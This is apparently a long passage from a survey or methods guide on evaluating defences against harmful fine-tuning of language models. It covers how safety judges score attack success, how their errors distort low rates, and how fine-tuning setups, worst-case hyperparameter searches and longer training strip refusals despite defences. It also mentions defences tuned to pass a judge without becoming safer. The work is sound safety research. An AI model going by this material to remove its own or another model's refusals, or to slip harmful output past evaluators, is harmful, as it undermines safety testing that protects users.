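The oldest method searches the answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as a success for the attacker. It is free and repeatable. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), a toolkit for testing fine-tuning defences, still uses it to compute ASR on AdvBench. But phrase matching counts evasions, irrelevant replies and gibberish as harmful, and it counts a harmful answer as a refusal if it contains "I cannot stress this enough". A model may also learn during fine-tuning to refuse in words that aren't on the list.

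Qi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues used a GPT-4 judge that rates each answer from 1 to 5 against a usage policy, and they counted only the 5s as successful attacks. Under that rule, a model that has moved from flat refusals to detailed answers with a few reservations, all scoring 4, still has an ASR of zero. *RASET* (2026) tested a comparable top-score rule against human labels and found that it raised no false alarms but missed more harmful answers. *SafeTuneBed* averages the scores instead, but an average of 2 can mean that every answer scored 2 or that a quarter scored 5 and the rest 1. Reporting how many answers received each score avoids both problems.

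Llama Guard is a family of classifiers that Meta fine-tuned from Llama models to label a conversation safe or unsafe against a list of hazards. It checks whether the content breaks a policy, not whether the answer does what the user asked. The HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the answer carries out the requested behaviour. JailbreakBench prompts Llama-3-70B, a general chat model, to apply a stricter test, under which an answer is unsafe only if it contains harmful content that addresses the request and gives specific details.

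StrongREJECT grades quality as well as compliance. A language model with a rubric decides whether the answer is a refusal ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$), and rates from 1 to 5 how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is. The score is

$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

so a refusal gets 0 and a fully specific, fully convincing answer gets 1. The averages that Hossain and colleagues give in TamperBench fit this formula. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct after malicious tampering, a mean refusal of 0.10, specificity of 4.82 and convincingness of 4.75 yield 0.85, the score they report.

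Readers shouldn't compare an average StrongREJECT score with an ASR, which is a share of prompts, unless the evaluator has applied a threshold. StrongREJECT has two versions, the rubric and a small Gemma model trained to imitate the rubric's scores. On the same tampered Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues got 0.85 from the rubric (with GPT-4o-mini) and 0.76 from the Gemma model. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 0.76 and 0.62.

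*JailMeter* (2026) describes three studies that all report an "attack success rate" but judge answers differently. One combines methods, filtering out answers that contain refusal phrases and then passing the rest to Llama Guard. Another relies on the HarmBench classifier, and the third uses a 1-to-5 policy score.

### JailbreakBench's comparison of six judges

In 2024, Chao and colleagues compared six judges with human labels. They generated 200 answers, mostly from Vicuna, an early open chat model, to jailbreak prompts based on AdvBench. Three experts labelled each answer, agreeing about 95% of the time, and the majority vote became the reference. They also added 100 harmless examples from XSTest, whose questions sound dangerous but aren't, to see which judges flag answers because of the topic alone.

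In the table, the false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that the judge labelled harmful, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful answers that it labelled harmless.

| Judge | Agreement with people | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
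| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The rates imply that 110 of the 300 answers were harmful and 190 harmless. A judge that labelled every answer harmless would therefore have agreed with people 63.3% of the time, more often than phrase matching did. Llama-3-70B had the highest agreement, matching people on one more answer than GPT-4. Chao and colleagues chose it because its weights are public, so nobody can change or withdraw it. The HarmBench classifier did badly largely because it labelled harmless XSTest examples as harmful, an error that matters less when every test prompt is harmful.

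GPT-4 was given a prompt from the PAIR attack here, so its 90.3% does not validate Qi and colleagues' judge, which uses a different prompt and threshold. None of the answers came from a model fine-tuned on GSM8K or Alpaca.

### What newer studies found

Later work gives less reason for confidence in language models as judges. Bin Safi had eight of them grade the same 900 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish, using the same rubric. The share graded as compliance ranged from 1.0% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 24.8% with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Of 900 answers from a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct graded none as compliance, while the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded 128 as compliance. The two judges still agreed on 78.0% of those answers, because most were refusals and both labelled them as such.

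The three small judges, with 8 or 9 billion parameters each, classed as evasion about three quarters of the answers that the reference judge labelled compliant. Many of the prompts asked for harmful content as fiction or history, and the rubric listed fiction and disclaimers as signs of evasion, so the judges were probably influenced by the style. They would make this mistake less often on the plain requests in DirectHarm4. Bin Safi also tested only general chat models giving one-word verdicts, not classifiers trained for safety. Still, a small local model is an attractive judge for anyone on a budget, and its mistakes here mostly made the tested model look safer.

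According to Bin Safi's table of related studies, Tamsal and Rusert (2026) found that the choice of evaluator inflated the measured change in fine-tuned models' safety about threefold.

The most critical study of judges, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), compares several of them, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance. But people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, so StrongREJECT had misclassified every harmless answer in the set. The result shows that judges are poor at classifying difficult cases, not that they misclassify half of all plain refusals.

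In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the HarmBench classifier matched human labels on 82.0% of a sample that deliberately included experiments with doubtful automatic labels. In *MultiBreak* (2026), Llama Guard marked many harmless answers unsafe, whereas Chao and colleagues had found the opposite fault in the first version. Reports that use Llama Guard as a judge therefore need to state its version. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) adds that researchers commonly validate judges on different datasets, which makes the judges' published accuracies hard to compare.

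### Why judge error swamps a low rate

Defences aim for an ASR of a few percent, and at that level a judge with 90% accuracy can produce mostly noise. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful answers, $\alpha$ the false positive rate and $\beta$ the false negative rate. The measured rate is

$$m = p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha .$$

With GPT-4's rates from the table and a true rate of 2%,

$$m = 0.02\times 0.909+0.98\times 0.100\approx 0.116 .$$

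The evaluator would report an attack success rate of 11.6%. Of the 400 answers to DirectHarm4's prompts, 8 would be harmful. The judge would flag about 7 of those along with 39 harmless ones, so about five in six flagged answers would be harmless.

The judge's errors distort changes in the attack success rate less than the rate itself, as long as its error rates stay the same. If the true rate rose from 2% to 6%, the measured rate would rise from 11.6% to 14.9%. The measurement captures most of the four-point rise but makes a tripling look like a modest increase.

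It is tempting to solve the equation for $p$ and correct the published figure:

$$p=\frac{m-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

JailbreakBench's results show why the formula fails with borrowed error rates. With Llama-3-70B as judge, PAIR succeeded on none of 100 behaviours against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Using that judge's rates from the table, the formula estimates the true ASR at −14%. If the judge flagged 11.6% of harmless answers, the chance of it flagging none out of 100 would be about one in 200,000.

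The false positive rate must have been far lower on Llama 2's answers than in the comparison, presumably because most were plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The 190 harmless answers in the comparison included failed jailbreaks and helpful replies to alarming-sounding questions. A judge's error rate therefore depends on the mixture of answers it is given. *A Coin Flip for Safety* names the attack, the model that answers and the subject of the request as things that alter this mixture.

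Fine-tuning can change how a model refuses, and this can affect how often the judge is wrong. The starting model may decline in one stock sentence, while the defended model declines and then explains why. In a hand check of 500 answers in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, the judge missed only 3 of 186 harmful answers but flagged 43 of 314 harmless ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then gave harmless related material, such as advice on prevention.

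Suppose the starting model and the defended model both have a true ASR of 2%, and the judge misses 9.1% of harmful answers from each. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of the starting model's harmless answers and 5% of the defended model's, the measured rates are 2.3% and 6.7%. The ASR appears to have nearly tripled under the defence, although the true rate is the same. The error can equally favour the defence if its training happens to produce the kind of refusal the judge recognises best.

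Labelling some of each model's answers by hand avoids borrowed rates. Suppose the judge flags 40 of 400 answers, and a reader finds that 12 of the 40 are harmful. The reader then checks 100 of the 360 unflagged answers and finds one more, which suggests 3.6 in all 360. The estimate is (12 + 3.6)/400, or 3.9%, instead of the raw 10%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects published rates using only the first step, multiplying the ASR by the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. That would give 3.0% here, because it leaves out the harmful answers the judge missed. The second step is imprecise, though, because finding one more or one fewer harmful answer among the 100 moves the estimate by almost a percentage point.

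### Incoherent answers

Fine-tuning can produce answers that few developers of judges anticipated. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on ARC, which has multiple-choice science questions, and on BoolQ, which has true-or-false questions. Some of the models then replied to harmful requests in the same format. Asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on BoolQ answered "FALSE". Llama Guard 3 marked that reply unsafe, along with many one-letter replies from a Qwen model trained on ARC.

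Such a reply does not help a criminal. The team's explanation is that these exchanges are unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Because the replies contain so little, the classifier's output may also depend mainly on the request.

The effect on the results can be large. For Qwen3-8B, Llama Guard 3 classified 6.80% of answers as harmful before fine-tuning, 7.03% after fine-tuning on GSM8K and 35.76% after ARC. Someone who saw only the ARC figure would conclude that science questions are very dangerous training data. SafeLoRA, a defence that adjusts the LoRA weights after training, reduced that figure to between 18% and 19%. Some of the improvement may come from the model writing sentences again rather than refusing more often, but the harmfulness figures alone cannot show how much.

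*RASET* reports that two other judges, the JailbreakBench judge and Llama Guard 4, can also count degenerate text as a successful attack.

A model that writes fluently may still have lost much of its ability. Hossain and colleagues looked for the settings that maximised Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score, with no limit on the damage to its other skills. The model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. It scored as very harmful, but the researchers doubt it could give anyone much practical help.

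Low ability can also make a model look safer. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, although they refused at similar rates (0.12 and 0.10). The smaller model scored lower because its answers were less specific and less convincing. A defence that damages a model's abilities could lower its StrongREJECT score in the same way without preserving any refusals.

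One remedy is a separate label for unusable answers. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) uses the labels "safe", "unsafe" and "invalid". GPT-4o labelled 88 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's Swahili answers safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. The ASR is 41% if invalid answers count as harmless, 59% if the evaluator drops them, and 72% if they count as harmful. Counting them as harmless and reporting how many there are is the clearest choice, because dropping them changes the set of prompts from model to model.

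### Refusal and harmfulness are different measurements

Refusal-phrase matching and SORRY-Bench's classifier measure whether the model declined or complied, while Llama Guard measures whether the content is harmful. Papers call both results the attack success rate (ASR), but the two measures give different results for several common kinds of answer.

| Answer to a harmful request | Did the model refuse? | Is the answer harmful? |
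|---|---|---|
| Declines, then offers advice on prevention | yes | no |
| Explains the risks without declining | no | no |
| Agrees eagerly but gives nothing usable | no | no |
| Apologises, then gives the instructions anyway | at first | yes |
| One letter, or gibberish | no | no |

The kind of answer in the fourth row also occurs without fine-tuning. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct said it couldn't help with the murder request, then gave tips on cleaning the clothes.

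An ASR that counts every non-refusal is often much higher than one that counts only compliance. In Bin Safi's first set of 900 answers, the reference judge classified 52.0% as non-refusals but only 16.9% as compliant, so the first ASR would be about three times the second. Judges also disagreed much less, in relative terms, about refusals. The highest non-refusal rate was 1.6 times the lowest, while the highest compliance rate was 24.8 times the lowest. Refusal is easier to recognise, but most people care more about compliance.

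Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SORRY-Bench's classifier with Llama Guard 3 on models fine-tuned on Alpaca, where incoherence was unlikely to be the cause. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, which suggests that the models gave a fair number of harmless answers without refusing. The two measures tracked each other more closely in larger models. For Llama-3.2-1B they often moved in opposite directions, with harmfulness falling between the first and fifth pass through the data while compliance rose overall. An evaluator with only one of these judges could report that further training made the model safer, or that it made it less safe. (RefusalGuard's safety metrics conflict as well, as a later section describes.)

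The main figure for a defence should be the share of harmful answers, because a harmless answer to a harmful request does no damage. The refusal rate should be reported beside it, since these defences claim to preserve refusals. After malicious tampering, the publicly released TAR model still refused 38% of the time, against 10% for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR therefore made some refusals last, and its lower harmfulness isn't only a result of the damage it does to the model. With most of the other published defences that Hossain and colleagues tested on Llama 3, the model refused about as rarely as the undefended one.

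If harmfulness stays level while refusals fall, the model may be giving careful, harmless answers or may have stopped making sense, and someone has to read the answers to find out which.

### Checks to run

Someone should read a sample of answers from the starting model, the model with plain fine-tuning and the model fine-tuned with the defence, without knowing which model wrote which answer. When the ASR is low, reading every flagged answer takes an hour or two. Reading 100 random unflagged answers per model will show whether the judge is missing a common kind of harmful answer.

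Hossain and colleagues sorted answers into six types: a direct reply, a continuation of the user's prompt followed by a reply, a continuation alone, a refusal, incoherent text and no output. These types work well on a labelling sheet for human readers, but a direct reply can still be harmless, so the sheet needs a separate column for harm. Written rules also help, because readers can disagree about labels. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of human readers choosing among six classes agreed on only 85.0% and 78.9% of the answers they both labelled.

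The answers on which the judge rated two models differently are especially worth checking, because they decide the comparison. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes such a check for pairs of fine-tuned models. Its authors agreed with their harmfulness judge on 91% of 80 answers, and with a second judge, which detected refusals of harmless requests, on 79% of 104. Answers chosen this way are harder to judge than average, so their error rates can't be used in the correction described earlier.

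**An evaluation should use two judges that work differently.** A reasonable pair would be a trained classifier and a large general model given JailbreakBench's prompt, rather than two small chat models, which may make the same mistakes. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between different judges' verdicts on individual answers, so it reports its results under several judges. If the defence beats plain fine-tuning under only one judge, the evaluator should read the answers on which the two disagree before claiming anything.

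Neither judge should have been used to build the defence. JailbreakBench bars entrants to its leaderboard from using its judge, because a method can be tuned to pass the judge without becoming safer. The paper should name the exact version of each judge and print its prompt, its threshold and the number of answers it put in each class. Those counts take no extra work to report, and they would have revealed the fault in the judge that classed none of 900 answers as compliant.

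**Measure coherence.** Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, which they compute with GPT-2, a small older language model. For an answer of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\log q(y_k\mid y_{<k})\Big),$$

where $q$ is the probability GPT-2 gives to each token after the ones before it. High values mean text that GPT-2 finds improbable, which often means text that makes no sense. In their Qwen3-4B runs, the harmfulness that Llama Guard reported rose with perplexity.

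Perplexity can also mislead, because a model stuck repeating one word produces very predictable text and can score well. The length of the answers and the share of repeated phrases will show this repetition, and a sudden drop in length will show one-letter replies.

When a fine-tuned model answers every prompt in its training format, ordinary prompts can't show whether it would still refuse. It is then essential to use the harmful requests already recommended, which are written in the form of the task. For ARC, they would be multiple-choice questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite work in which that format alone got models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse, so the model must also be tested this way before fine-tuning.

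## Setting up the fine-tuning that the defence must withstand

A defence that holds through one fine-tuning run may fail in a slightly different one, so an ASR means little without the details of the training that preceded it. The evaluator has to choose the data and training settings, and decide whether the run represents an ordinary customer or someone trying to remove the refusals.

### Harmful examples, mixtures and benign data

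The smallest test uses only a handful of harmful examples, like the ten-example sets of Qi and colleagues. It takes little compute and usually severely damages an undefended model, so it shows whether a defence can prevent refusals from collapsing. But the data contains no task, so the test cannot show whether the defended model can still learn one.

Researchers who design defences for fine-tuning services usually mix harmful examples into an ordinary task. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, use 1,000 examples by default, of which 80% come from GSM8K and 20% are harmful. They train with LoRA for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and average over three random seeds. Their defence, also called Antibody, begins during safety training with a penalty much like Booster's. During the customer's fine-tuning, it compares the probability of each wanted answer $y_i$ with that of a stock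 refusal $y_r$:

$$r_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi(y_r\mid x_i)},\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(r_j/\tau)}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$ within its batch, and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. If the model still tends to refuse the request $x_i$, the example gets a small weight and the model learns little from it.

The team varied the harmful share of the data and measured the percentage of harmful answers to 699 BeaverTails prompts.

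| Harmful share of the data | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.05% | 10.68% | 15.59% | 23.94% | 27.85% |
| Booster | 1.38% | 1.76% | 2.91% | 9.06% | 13.49% |
| Antibody | 0.95% | 1.14% | 0.95% | 1.24% | 1.29% |

When 5% of the fine-tuning data is harmful, Booster looks almost as good as Antibody, but at 20% it lets through about seven times as many harmful answers. Testing at only one ratio would have missed one of these results. The 0% column, which is benign fine-tuning, is a very weak test of either defence because plain fine-tuning ended at only 2.05% harmful answers, so Antibody's advantage amounts to about eight answers out of 699.

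Defences need a separate test on benign data, because a method that relies on detecting harmful examples won't find any there. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 benign examples and 300 steps of LoRA training, and extends some runs to 1,000 steps to see whether the loss of safety persists.

The choice of task can matter as much as the harmful share. Antibody's harmful rate was 1.24% with both GSM8K and a news classification task, but 24.18% with AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Lisa, an older defence that alternates between the customer's data and safety examples, did better with AlpacaEval, at 11.44%. The AlpacaEval run also lasted 100 epochs and used only one seed, so the instructions may not fully explain the difference. Still, testing Antibody only on narrow tasks would have made it look much stronger than it is on general ones.

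### Nearly the same data, very different results

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a defence that a developer applies before releasing a model. PATCHER simulates several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the model to give safe answers both with and without that change, by minimising

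$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta).$$

PATCHER's default test also mixes 200 harmful examples with 800 from GSM8K, so a reader could easily mistake the two papers' tests for the same experiment.

| | Antibody | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Training method | LoRA | full fine-tuning |
| Length | 20 epochs, about 1,250 steps | 8 epochs, 2,000 steps |
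| Seeds | 3 | 5 |
| Harmful prompts | BeaverTails | AdvBench, BeaverTails, HEx-PHI |
| Judge | moderation classifier | Qwen3-Max, top score only |
| After plain fine-tuning | 23.94% | 56.0% (AdvBench) |
| With Booster | 9.06% | 57.4% (AdvBench) |
| With the paper's own defence | 1.24% | 18.2% (AdvBench) |

Ranking the defences by the last row, where Antibody is far ahead, would be a mistake because Booster's results differ so much between the two experiments. Booster removed more than half of the harmful answers in one and none in the other, although PATCHER's developers had searched for good Booster settings. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference was responsible.

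Changing only the judge affects the results considerably. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced Qwen3-Max as the judge in the PATCHER experiment, the ASR on AdvBench was 29.2% after plain fine-tuning and 20.5% with PATCHER. The ASR was still lower with the defence, but the difference shrank from 38 points to 9.

The source of the harmful examples also matters. Huang and colleagues say that the examples used to build a defence must differ from those used to attack it, since otherwise the defender already knows the attack. PATCHER's default test barely satisfies this rule, because the two sets come from different parts of the same dataset, BeaverTails. Harmful examples from an unfamiliar source are a harder test. When they came from an unrelated collection, the ASR on AdvBench was 71.4% with PATCHER and 76.1% without it, though PATCHER kept more of its advantage on the other two prompt sets.

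A fair ranking requires putting every defence through the same fine-tuning run. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) does this for Vaccine, Booster, Lisa, SaLoRA, SafeLoRA and Antibody, with 1,000 task examples, 20 epochs and a shared optimiser, learning rate and batch size. Even then, the ranking holds only for that run. Booster's rise between 5% and 20% harmful data shows that the order can depend on the share of harmful data the evaluator chooses.

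### Choosing the settings by task performance

Fine-tuning has many settings, including the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), the rank of the LoRA matrices, the layers they apply to and the number of epochs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues complain that safety researchers often pick these arbitrarily. The papers that introduced SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, for example, differ in all four settings and in their prompts and judges.

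One proposal is to choose the fine-tuning settings as a practitioner would, by accuracy on held-out questions from the task. If the learning rate is so low that the model learns nothing, its refusals will probably survive with or without a defence, so the test won't show whether the defence preserves them while the model learns.

Their search was small enough to copy. For each model and task, they tried two LoRA ranks (16 and 64) and two choices of layers, trained for five epochs, and picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 45.9% to 68.5%. They did not vary the learning rate, though the same argument applies to it. They also warn that some models may have scored too low because their answers were in an unexpected format, so part of the improvement may come from learning how to present an answer. The method does not suit Alpaca,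 which has no standard measure of success.

The learning rate deserves particular suspicion. Huang and colleagues chose 0.00001 for their own demonstrations, partly because it did not raise harmfulness much and still allowed good accuracy on the task. They argue, reasonably, that a provider would prefer such a setting. But the default tests of Antibody, PATCHER and *Beyond Average Safety* all use the same rate. A rate chosen partly because it does little damage to safety makes an easy test, especially for PATCHER, whose developers assume that attackers can pick any rate.

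In PATCHER's additional experiments, the defended model reached only 16.6% or 20.0% on GSM8K, depending on the rank, when fine-tuned with LoRA at the default learning rate, compared with 29.6% under full fine-tuning. An evaluation using only that LoRA setting would have measured the safety of a model that had learned much less of the task. At a higher learning rate, the model's ASR under LoRA rose above 60%, although this was still the lowest of the defences tested.

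Three rules follow for a test of ordinary fine-tuning:

- Choose the settings from plain fine-tuning, using task accuracy alone, before looking at any ASR.
- Give the defended model a search of the same size, because a defence may need a different learning rate to learn the task equally well.
- If the search also covers the defence's own settings, choose them with harmful prompts that do not appear in the final test.

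### The stopping point

When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on other benign data, harmfulness often peaked early, as it had with GSM8K, usually in the first one or two epochs. By the fifth epoch, both 8B models were about as harmful as before training. Qwen3-4B, which had given harmful answers to 27% of the prompts at the start, ended up safer. Only Llama-3.2-1B showed an average increase in harmfulness. The researchers don't know why harmfulness falls after the early peak.

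The result of an evaluation can therefore depend on when fine-tuning stops. An evaluator who stops after one epoch may find serious damage and credit a defence with preventing it, even though four more epochs would have removed much of it without the defence. Task accuracy was generally highest at the last epoch, so most practitioners would deploy that version. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on science questions, the most accurate checkpoint gave harmful answers to 3.62% of prompts, compared with 5.11% for the starting model, so a defence tested at that point would have had no increase in harmful answers to prevent.

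A defence may also slow learning, so that after two epochs the defended model has learned only as much as the undefended model had after one. It would then be at an earlier point in the same rise and fall in harmfulness, and could look safer because its harmfulness has not yet risen, or less safe because it has not yet fallen. Saving a checkpoint after every epoch, and comparing the models at similar task accuracy as well as at the same epoch, would reveal this.

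The recovery may not be general, because the study used only LoRA and fairly small models. Other studies have found heavy damage from full fine-tuning on benign data, as Guo and colleagues did with 100 Alpaca examples. With harmful data, by contrast, more training tends to do more damage. When Nguyen and colleagues extended their harmful fine-tuning from 10 epochs to 100, the share of harmful answers rose significantly with Booster but stayed below 10% with Antibody. *Safety Anchor* (2026) likewise lengthens its standard run of harmful fine-tuning from 20 epochs to 50 to test stability.

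### Searching for the worst case

When a model's weights are public, the attacker chooses the fine-tuning settings, so a test with fixed settings can badly overstate a defence's strength. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, but that outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

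TamperBench replaces the fixed run with the search described earlier, which looks for the settings that make the model most harmful while lowering its MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. The limit is relative, so a model that starts at 45% may drop to 40.5%. The search tries 40 combinations of settings for each pair of attack and model, for a total of 7,560 trials across nine attacks and 21 models.

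Every model's worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74, with or without a defence. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, showed no sign that size helps. The team themselves applied seven defences to each of three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven left average harmfulness under deliberate attack within 0.04 of the undefended figure.

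The most damaging attack was usually fine-tuning on prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data came close, with an average score of 0.82 against 0.84. An evaluator who cannot reproduce the specialised attack can therefore get a similar result with ordinary harmful fine-tuning, provided they search the settings thoroughly.

The search has two weaknesses. The MMLU-Pro score comes from 560 questions, so a score near 45% has a standard error of about 2 points, while the limit allows a drop of only 4.5 points. Some of the selected models have probably lost more ability than the rule permits. The limit is also relative to the defended model's own score before the attack. Two of the seven defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, had already cut the Llama models' scores to between 7% and 9%, roughly what guessing would achieve on questions with up to ten options, so keeping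 90% of that score doesn't show that a model is still useful. Measuring the loss from the undefended starting model would be better. These weaknesses don't account for the defences' failures, because most of the defences kept reasonable MMLU-Pro scores and still failed.

A fair test also requires tuning the defence, as the team did with Booster and one other method against their weaker attack. The tuned versions usually reduced the model's ability less than the original papers' settings did, but they still failed against the full-strength attack.

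### Continuing the training

An attacker can also train for longer. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined 15 defences in *A Few Steps Further* and argue that each one protects only against a limited attacker. Some defend against small changes to the weights, for instance, and others against a short simulated attack. Once the weights are public, an attacker can exceed those limits.

They tested six of the defences on four models, fine-tuning on harmful data alone at three learning rates. Each run lasted three epochs, or 3,375 steps, and they measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points. In all 72 defended runs, the model ended more harmful than at release, and the average increase in StrongREJECT score was 0.372.

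The smallest of those increases in harmfulness since release was only 0.022, so comparing the defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made practically no difference after three epochs. In most defended runs, harmfulness began rising within the first epoch, during the same part of training as in the undefended model.

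Some results were better for the defences. VAA, which gives extra weight during safety training to the examples a model handles worst, kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. But the defended Zephyr scored only 0.425 on general ability before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one. On Qwen3-8B, VAA let harmfulness rise to 0.363, but the model's general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255 by the end, which made it less useful to an attacker. Some defences, including CTRAP and SDD, aim solely to cause this kind of loss.

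Each run used a single seed, and all used the same harmful data, so small differences between defences may be chance. The three epochs repeat the same 9,000 examples, so the study tests longer training but not a larger amount of harmful data. VAA might still fail on Zephyr after more than three epochs. The general pattern is consistent enough to hold despite these limitations.

Evaluators should plot harmfulness and ability against the number of training steps, with the undefended model on the same graph. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a check from research on image classifiers, which is to double the length of the attack and see whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the original attack was too short to support a claim of resistance.

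### Scoring the whole run

A graph for every model is hard to compare, so Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, reduce the run to one number, the tamper resistance integral. With $S(t)$ for safety and $C(t)$ for general ability after $t$ of $T$ steps, and averaged over the run so that it stays below 1, it is

$$\text{TRI}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

Suppose two models keep an ability of 0.6 throughout a 500-step attack, and each one's safety drops suddenly from 0.95 to 0.20. If the first drops at step 50 and the second at step 400, their scores are about 0.17 and 0.48. A test at the end of training would give them equal scores, although the second kept its safety for eight times as many steps.

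Dahlgren and Muhamed measured eleven models every 100 steps. Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no special defence, had the best score, 0.358. Among three defended versions of Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training (LAT) scored 0.321, representation rerouting 0.297 and TAR 0.145 (0.161 in the paper's text). The undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so the gap between LAT and no defence is far too small to be meaningful, and the two models are also based on different versions of Llama.

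These scores measure safety as the share of wrong answers on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, rather than as refusal, so a model can raise its score by failing to answer properly. TAR's average safety of 0.917 implies that it got about 8% of the questions right, whereas guessing among four options would get 25%. It probably failed to give valid answers much of the time, which fits the finding by Hossain and colleagues that TAR often ignores the required answer format. An evaluator interested in refusals could use one minus the ASR for $S(t)$ instead.

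Multiplying safety by ability also assumes that a defence should keep the model useful and safe at every stage. The score falls when a model's ability collapses under attack, so it penalises CTRAP and SDD, which are designed to cause that collapse. For deliberate attacks on public weights, the more relevant figure is the model's highest harmfulness while it is still capable, since an attacker can stop at that point and keep that version.

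### Accidental damage and deliberate attack

Someone who has built a defence for a fine-tuning service could object that much of this is irrelevant to their case. The provider controls the training there, and Huang and colleagues think more customers upload harmful data by mistake than on purpose. A defence against accidents does not need to withstand 40 searches by an attacker who owns the weights.

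TamperBench's own results support this objection. CRL, a defence that trains the model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently, left Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score under deliberate attacks unchanged at 0.85. Under benign fine-tuning, with the most harmful settings the search could find, it lowered the average from 0.35 to 0.26. This modest benefit matters to a developer who only wants to teach the model a task, and judging CRL by the deliberate attacks alone would hide it.

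But the objection holds only for claims that are equally narrow. Testing benign fine-tuning with one learning rate does not show that a defence "prevents safety degradation", because well-meaning developers with public weights use many settings. A service can fix the settings but not the data, and some customers will deliberately choose harmful examples. PATCHER's ASR also depended on the optimiser, ranging from 4.0% with one to 44.9% with another. A provider can avoid the worse optimiser, but anyone who downloads the weights can use it, so the higher figure is the relevant one for public weights.

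### The fine-tuning that each claim requires

Every row below also needs plain fine-tuning under the same conditions, and several seeds.

| Claim | Fine-tuning to run |
|---|---|
| Refusals survive ordinary customer fine-tuning on a service | Benign data from several tasks, including general instructions; the provider's settings, chosen by task accuracy; a test after every epoch |
| Refusals survive some harmful data in a customer's upload | A task mixed with harmful examples at several ratios, including 0%; harmful examples from a collection the defence has not used |
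| A handful of harmful examples cannot undo the safety training | Small sets of harmful examples only, drawn several times; no conclusion about larger sets |
| Well-meaning developers can safely fine-tune the public weights | Benign data; both LoRA and full fine-tuning; a range of learning rates and lengths that teach the task |
| One defence is better than another | The same model, data, prompts and judge for both, with an equal search for good settings; more than one harmful ratio |
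| The defence delays deliberate removal of refusals | Harmful data only; harmfulness and ability at many points, beside an undefended model |
| The defence resists deliberate removal of refusals from public weights | Several kinds of attack, each with a search over settings; a limit on lost ability, measured from the undefended model; longer training until harmfulness stops rising |

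## Deciding whether attack success is back at the starting model's level

Papers on fine-tuning defences often conclude that a model kept its refusals if its ASR ended close to where it began. *RefusalGuard*, for example, describes its ASRs as "comparable to base safety-aligned models". To check such a claim, an evaluator needs the starting model's ASR under the same conditions, and a rule for how much higher the defended model's ASR may be. The starting model's ASR can vary with the test conditions, and a few hundred prompts are often too few to distinguish a small rise from none.

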